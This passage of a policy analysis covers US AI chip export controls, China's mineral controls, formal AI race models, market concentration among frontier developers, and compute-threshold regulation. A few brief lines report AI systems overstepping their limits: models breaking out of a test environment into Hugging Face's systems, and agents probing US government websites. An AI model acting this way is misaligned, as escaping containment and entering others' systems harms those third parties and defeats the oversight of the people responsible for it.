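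This is fairly weak evidence. Jin and colleagues guessed users' countries from the time of day, and counted all activity in 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, those 18 hours include the whole European working day and the American morning. One of the four announcements, the CHIPS Act, mainly subsidized American factories. Another came in early December 2024, less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3, and that release could have caused a burst of copying even without the controls.

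Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more papers on saving compute after the 2022 controls, relative to American researchers. But the comparison used numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, so the difference could partly reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI research.

Both arguments may be right about different controls. A ban on foreign AI chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while a ban on chipmaking equipment and HBM keeps Huawei from producing enough. Beijing seems to agree about the first effect, since it restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. For now supply, rather than demand, limits Huawei, so more customers can't raise its output much. The revenue could still pay for factories that matter after 2030.

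More efficient methods also do less to close the gap than critics often assume, because American developers can copy what DeepSeek publishes and use it on far more chips.

### Why there is no comparison group

A clean test would compare China with a similar country that kept its access to American chips, but no such country exists. India and the European Union kept most of their access but had no AI industry comparable to China's in 2022. The United States isn't a suitable comparison either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls and American companies then increased their spending on AI enormously. China's share of compute would therefore probably have fallen even without the controls.

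The treatment also changed repeatedly. The H20 chip was legal, then banned, then legal in the United States but restricted in China. Chinese companies expected each new restriction and stockpiled chips before it. Distillation affects the outcome too, because it lets Chinese developers learn from American models. Without it, the same shortage of chips might have produced a much larger gap between Chinese and American models.

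Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese developers that had large stocks of Nvidia chips in October 2023 with similar ones that didn't, to see whose models improved faster. But the companies that stockpiled may also have been better managed, and those that bought smuggled chips have good reason to hide it.

### China's mineral controls and the Nexperia dispute

China has used its own position in the supply chain in the same way. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new chip controls. According to the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony. American buyers therefore have far more alternatives for antimony. In April 2025 China introduced controls on some rare earths, metals used in strong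 magnets and many electronic components, and in October it greatly expanded them. The expanded rules would have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used in making advanced chips.

China suspended the October rules and the minerals ban in November 2025, after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a truce in South Korea. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down. The mineral controls created pressure much faster than the American chip controls did, because factories use up magnets and metals and must stop when their stocks run out, whereas a data center can use its existing chips for years. But other countries already know how to refine rare earths and could replace much of China's supply with several years of investment, while China would have to learn how to build EUV machines before it could replace ASML's.

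The 2025 dispute over Nexperia shows that a company can disrupt an industry without having advanced technology. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips, many of them for cars, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30 the Dutch government took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions because it feared management would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on October 4 by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America, and other carmakers had warned of shortages.

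Nexperia's European factories made the wafers and its Chinese plants turned most of them into finished chips, so neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government could keep production going alone. China began to allow exports again in November 2025, and the Dutch government then suspended its order. American chip designers face a similar problem with split production, since TSMC makes some of their wafers in Arizona but packages them in Taiwan.

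Chips still give the United States and its allies more leverage than these cases might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to an interruption in semiconductor supply. China makes so many of the world's electronic goods that a shortage of foreign chips would stop much more of its production than of America's.

The truce was barely holding in late November 2026. On November 9 China extended the pause on its expanded rare earth controls for two months, to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24 it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to January 27. Between the two announcements, Washington issued its rule on remote access and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents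 and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. The previous pause had lasted a year. The shorter extensions allow Beijing to restore the mineral controls soon after it learns how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

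## Formal models of races and chokepoints

Formal models can vary the number of leading developers in an AI race while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with the real race. Their results depend heavily on their assumptions, and fairly small changes to those assumptions can reverse them.

### Racing to the precipice

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

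score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which is enough to close the largest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but only a quarter of it if µ is 4.

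Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard powerful AI is to build. All teams then choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival instead of losing to it is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now more dangerous if it does. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

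s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the chance is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the second team (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to challenge if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, which means taking almost no precautions when the top two are nearly tied.

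The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when enmity is at its maximum.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger throughout the table, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

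Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the first row at µ = 1, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. In their model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Knowing rivals' capabilities can be much more dangerous than knowing only one's own, as in the third column of figures, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability than all teams are to be weak. But at low enmity, knowing only one's own can be more dangerous. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

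### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. For two states with scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. Risk usually rises with m, since cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead settles the race.

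Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Even then the difference may be small, since the original formulas with no luck give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can backfire. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose it knowing how the race turned out.

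They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own caution. In the version where states know nothing about capabilities, this change cuts the safety they choose by 45% at an enmity of 0.9. AI probably fits the model better when the loser can also cause a disaster, because a developer in second place still trains and deploys models.

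*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race of many rounds between two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one example, a laggard that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, but if it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance of disaster. A laggard takes the risk when enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. If it is too far behind to win, it waits, so the race is also safer when the gap stays wide.

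Safety research can also increase the total risk of disaster in this model. At an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if deployment carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the total risk can be higher than before. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

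These results have conflicting implications for the present distribution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes mainly from the close race among the leading American companies, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it could come from the Chinese developers behind them, if those developers are hostile enough and close enough to gamble.

All three models assume a single large prize that goes to whoever finishes first. The AI industry hasn't worked like that so far. The lead changed six times in less than a year, and the companies that lost it kept their customers and released new models. A temporary lead gives a developer less reason to take extreme risks than a permanent one would. The assumption would become more realistic if AI systems took over enough research for the leader to stay ahead permanently.

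The models also assume that safety work always reduces performance. In practice, customers pay for reliable AI models, so some safety work helps a developer compete. Both Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues draw each competitor's capability independently, whereas real followers copy and distill the leaders' AI models, which keeps the gaps small. Because of these simplifications, the percentages can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they aren't forecasts. The most dependable result is that less enmity lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged in all three models. The effect of having fewer competitors is less certain.

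### How states use central positions

Governments can also try to change who is in the race by cutting rivals off from something they need. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a few states can do this. They describe the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks or companies, joined by ties. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because most of the other users, information and experience are there. A few nodes therefore become hubs, which are hard to leave unless many others leave at the same time.

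A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, and exclude countries from it. On the internet, American agencies collected huge amounts of data from American companies, but they had no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off.

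AI hardware fits this account fairly well. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips partly because other programmers already do, and TSMC's long experience makes it hard to replace. The US government can use the chokepoint because it has an agency that licenses chip exports, though its authority over rented computing is less certain. Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet in detail but mentioned chip supply only briefly. A chip factory is also harder to copy than a messaging system, so a chokepoint in chips may last longer than their cases suggest.

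Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build around it. Suppose a country would lose $200 billion if a supplier's government cut it off, and developing its own alternative would cost $20 billion a year. The alternative is worth building if the annual chance of being cut off is above 10%. If a first ban raises the country's estimate of that chance from 2% to 20%, its expected loss rises from $4 billion to $40 billion a year, and it starts building. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States barred the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018. Beijing's later limits on imports of Nvidia chips fit this pattern.

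Those who want an alternative can't always build one, as Huawei's shortage of memory shows. Farrell and Newman think America's allies could damage its position more than its rivals could, because the allies control important nodes themselves. In chips, this applies most clearly to the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Washington therefore has good reason to use its chokepoints in ways those governments accept.

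### Why AI might end up with few suppliers

Hubs also form for ordinary commercial reasons. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve it more cheaply than several. Developing a model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs little. If F is the cost of development, v the cost of serving a user and q the number of users, then

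average cost = F/q + v.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $50 per user per year to run. In one year a company with 100 million users has an average cost of $60 per user, and one with 5 million users has an average cost of $250. The smaller company can't match the larger one's price without losing money. OpenAI also had high development costs in 2024, when it spent much more on research compute than on inference.

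Other factors have the same effect. One model can both write software and plan holidays, so a developer can enter a new business without paying for a new model. Conversations with users provide training data, and the best engineers and chips are scarce. Companies can also expand into neighboring stages of production. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models on them and puts the models into its search engine and office software. A newcomer might then have to enter several markets at once.

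Vipra and Korinek expect much more competition behind the frontier, where developers need fewer chips and less specialized staff and can build on open models. In 2023 they doubted that small developers could catch up by imitating leading models, citing research in which the imitations lacked the originals' breadth. That now looks too pessimistic, because Chinese open-weight models, some apparently trained partly on American models' answers, were only about four months behind in 2026.

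The frontier hasn't become a monopoly either. One likely reason is that models go out of date quickly. GPT-5 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about three months, and OpenAI then had to pay for another model to regain it. High development costs that recur every few months keep small companies out, but they don't protect the leader from other rich companies. Vipra and Korinek also allowed for a small group of leaders, so the record fits the milder version of their prediction.

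Integration continued in September 2026, when Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*). Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had listed Nvidia as one of Hugging Face's investors, along with competing chip designers such as AMD, Google and Amazon. They had also warned that large companies might try to dominate open-source AI to strengthen their position elsewhere.

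The deal could increase competition among model developers while making them more dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies can run good models, so it has a strong interest in keeping the site open, as it has promised to do. But Nvidia could also make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's, and it could see which companies download which models. Developers could move their files to another site fairly easily, but moving the whole community of users would be harder, which is the kind of lock-in that Farrell and Newman describe.

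A dispute over Cursor is a clearer case of a supplier using its position. Vipra and Korinek warned that a developer could deny its models to companies that compete with it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the date (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). SpaceX has its own AI models, so Cursor had an alternative, but losing access could have ruined an independent company that had built its product around a single supplier.

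### Do a few companies coordinate more easily?

Having few competitors should also make agreements easier. Six companies form 15 pairs of rivals that need to trust each other, while the 72 projects in the 2020 survey of AGI developers would form 2,556. With fewer companies it is also easier to notice if one breaks an agreement.

The leading companies responded to one another quickly in September 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged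 to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch* (2026).

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court.

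This is good evidence that a small group can agree quickly on procedures, but poor evidence that it can agree to slow down. Outside evaluators and auditors cost a company little compared with delaying a model. None of the commitments these outlets describe limits how fast anyone may train or release models. OpenAI paused training its latest models in September, but it acted alone, after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which own much of the computing power, and every Chinese developer. Chinese models trail the signatories' by a few months, so the signatories could lose their lead if they stopped for longer than that, unless Chinese progress slowed too.

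The evaluators could still matter if they made a later agreement on the pace of development easier to check. The race models suggest that a company has less reason to cut corners when it learns that its rival is being careful, but may have more when it learns that its rival is almost level. Evaluators might therefore do better to publish their safety findings and keep details of unreleased capabilities confidential, although regulators would probably need to see both.

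An agreement to slow down could also break competition law. Companies that jointly delay their products restrict supply, as a cartel does, even if their purpose is safety. Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition authorities say in advance which safety agreements they will allow. For rival states, Stafford and Trager propose in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the laggard give up one dangerous technology and the leader share other discoveries in return. Both sides would keep the agreement out of self-interest, but when the rewards of leading are high, they would do so only if the gap between them is within certain sizes.

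### The objection that oversight concentrates power

The features that make a small group of companies easy to oversee also make it powerful. A few companies could charge high prices, decide which businesses get access and lobby the officials who regulate them. If much of the economy relied on one model, a flaw in it could cause failures in many industries at once. Vipra and Korinek also point out that the cost of complying with rules is largely fixed, so large companies can bear it more easily than new ones. Safety rules could therefore protect the companies they were meant to restrain. OpenAI and Google have both asked for regulation.

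Governments gain power too. A single letter demanding export licenses made Anthropic switch off two of its models for everyone. A government with worse motives could use the same method to deprive its opponents of AI.

Defenders of concentrated oversight reply that high costs will keep the number of frontier developers small whatever regulators do, so the practical choice is whether those few are supervised. This argument is fairly strong for the frontier but weaker for rules that would also stop smaller developers from releasing open models, because those models are now the main source of competition. Defenders can also argue that a company without close rivals has less reason to rush and more reason to prevent accidents, since it would bear more of the resulting losses. That argument depends on the company expecting to pay for the harm it causes, but it might not pay after a very large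 disaster.

Vipra and Korinek would treat the leading developers somewhat like electricity companies. Regulators would set standards for safety and reliability, require fair access for customers, and prevent the developers from using their position to take over other markets. Competition authorities would keep the market open to newcomers and could break companies up. This answers much of the objection about corporate power, provided that regulators stay independent of the companies. It does less to address government power, because a regulator that can order a developer to serve everyone fairly can probably also order it to stop serving someone, and courts and legislatures would have to limit that power.

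Open-weight models limit both kinds of power, because neither a company nor a government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This also means that nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. People who fear misuse or accidents more than domination by companies or governments tend to accept more concentration of power, while those with the opposite priority tend to accept more open models. The formal race models can't settle this disagreement, because they count a safe victory as good for whichever team wins and leave out what that team does with its power afterwards.

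## Trials of rules that act through computing power

Governments that want to supervise frontier developers need a way to find them and make them comply. The most developed proposal is to do this through computing power, and several governments have now tried it. The European Union, California and New York use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties, while the US federal government also restricts who can buy or rent chips.

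### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues based their 2024 case for governing compute on four properties: large data centers are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, chips are easy to count and measure, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. The table gives their ratings of each input and of the finished model.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
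|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, and experience since 2024 supports some better than others.

The largest sites have become easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues' example of an AI supercomputer had 20,000 H100s and drew a little over 25 megawatts. Colossus 2 drew almost 40 times as much in September 2026, and analysts can follow its growth by satellite. Smaller clusters are harder to detect because they can draw as little power as an ordinary data center. At an H100's rate of 1,450 watts per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed only about 3 megawatts.

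Finding a building also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, as Sastry and colleagues warned. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

Those who physically hold the chips have been able to exclude others from using them. A cloud company can disconnect a customer in minutes. A government that controls only exports loses this power once a chip is abroad, which is why smuggled chips keep working.

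Only owners can easily count their chips, and outsiders have overestimated Amazon's Trainium2 stock by more than a million chips. Sastry and colleagues distinguished measuring hardware from measuring how much compute went into a particular model, and said there was no full standard for the latter. Legal thresholds depend on the compute that went into a model, but outside estimates for models such as GPT-5 are so uncertain that a regulator has to rely on the developer's figure.

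The concentration of supply has held up best. Google and Amazon design their own chips but still depend on TSMC and on ASML's machines, and Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and its developer must notify the European Commission (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, *Position*, 2024). The developer must also test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. An open license doesn't remove these duties (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if its capabilities are comparable.

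The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company with inadequate safeguards can now be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at its mid-2026 rate of $46 billion a year, the fine could be about $1.4 billion. The Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

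The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal questions in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some news reports merge the two, giving the impression that the Commission questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities. The number of companies that received the safety questions isn't public. Cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies did too.

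A request for information is an early step and doesn't imply a violation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office may lack the capacity to be tougher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

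People also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a developer hasn't released. Zhang (2026) points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Virkkunen's reading seems strongest for a model that the developer plans to sell in Europe. It is much weaker for one that a developer keeps permanently for its own research, although such a model could have the greatest effect on who leads.

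### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later rounds of training. This threshold is ten times the European figure. Developers above it must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

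New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsors first proposed a test based on a developer's training spending, but lawmakers replaced it with California's combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. According to Zhang, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act names development itself as a trigger. Zhang finds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment, and that risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits cover training only indirectly.

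The revenue test spares small companies, but it can also miss a well-funded newcomer. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 29 days, or roughly 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, that is

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million.

A company as well funded as Moonshot could pay for such a run with investors' money while earning almost no revenue. It would then have only the lighter duties in California.

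### How many developers the thresholds reach

Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025. They come from twelve developers, of which seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the others are Mistral of France and Aramco of Saudi Arabia. The European rules may currently bind fewer than twelve, because some of these developers may not offer their models in Europe, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Other developers will have trained models with at least 10^25 FLOP since the newest on the list.

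Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, have no estimate, so available hardware is a better guide to the Californian law's current reach. At the end of 2025, each of the five American developers with the most compute had at least 600,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days. All five also pass the revenue test, SpaceXAI through its parent company. The law's heaviest duties therefore probably apply to these five and perhaps a few others, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

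These numbers will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They start with the growth of compute used for AI. One source put it at 3.4x a year and historical data at 6.3x, and they gave the first figure three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1.

They then assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get the ranges in the table.

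| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

So far the forecast looks reasonable. Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and its list reached 33 by mid-2025. At that pace the total would have been about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks fall below the threshold but can't rule out, so the true count could have been higher. The list stops in mid-2025, so it can't be used to test the forecasts for 2026 and later.

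Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020–2023, and its intervals contained every actual count. This test is weaker than they suggest, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017–2023. In a separate forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its figure for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both studies rely on Epoch AI's register of notable models. Epoch AI's less aggressive scenario for 2027 gives about 10 models, and its more aggressive one gives about 80.

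The number of developers to supervise need not grow as fast as the number of models. The 33 models came from 12 developers. At that ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, but this is probably too high because established companies keep releasing new models. Regulators could also define the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year to come within a tenth of the largest one's compute, with little change through 2028. A relative threshold would therefore keep the workload steady, but a model that was dangerous near the frontier would stay just as dangerous after it fell outside the rule.

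### Checking where chips are

Thresholds work only if developers report honestly or someone can check. One proposal is for chips to prove roughly where they are, which would help the United States enforce its export controls. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

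maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

away. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third more slowly, so the real distance is probably below 1,000 kilometers. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip isn't there or anywhere farther north in China. An answer after 30 milliseconds would allow 4,500 kilometers, which includes Shanghai. That wouldn't show that the chip was in China, because a busy network can delay an answer from next door. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one.

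In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had been diverted.

Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 it said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20, so Nvidia also had sales to protect. But a location check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, and by December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that lets data center owners check where their chips are. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the checks should be compulsory and who should see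 the results. Optional checks do little against smuggling, because smugglers have no reason to install the software.

### Checking who rents them

A chip in Singapore passes a location check even if a company in Beijing is using it remotely. Controlling remote use requires cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could assist cyberattacks.

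The November 2026 rule on remote access makes such checks necessary in practice. Whether a chip supplier needs a license depends on which of the data center's customers are headquartered in China and how much each rents, and the supplier has to learn this from the data center's operator. In its reports on distillation, Anthropic says that thousands of fraudulent accounts gained access to Claude, which suggests how hard it is to check customers who hide who they are. Renting hundreds of chips for months should be harder to disguise than opening a chatbot account, because it involves large contracts and payments.

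Governments would also learn something about American developers from customer checks. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a few cloud companies could report most of their large training runs. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mainly use their own chips, so no outside supplier could report on their laboratories' compute. Together, those laboratories had about 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

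### Verifying an agreement between countries

An international agreement to limit AI development would need stronger evidence than company reports, because each government would expect the others to protect their own developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, monitoring of computing work that keeps its details confidential, and chips that run large training jobs only if several parties consent. They present these as possibilities and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

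A register would make random inspections possible. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and can tell what each has been doing, the chance that they find at least one of the offending chips is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The hard part is determining what a chip has been used for without exposing trade or military secrets. Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda that favors building the capacity for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, still listed how to monitor known compute as an open question.

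Unregistered chips are the other problem. Even the low estimate of chips smuggled into China, equivalent to 290,000 H100s, would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. Anyone starting a register now would have to find most of those chips before they could rule out such a run. A register would be more useful for detecting an attempt to stay at the frontier for years, because that takes a steady supply of new chips, which come from a few factories.

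### Objections to governing through compute

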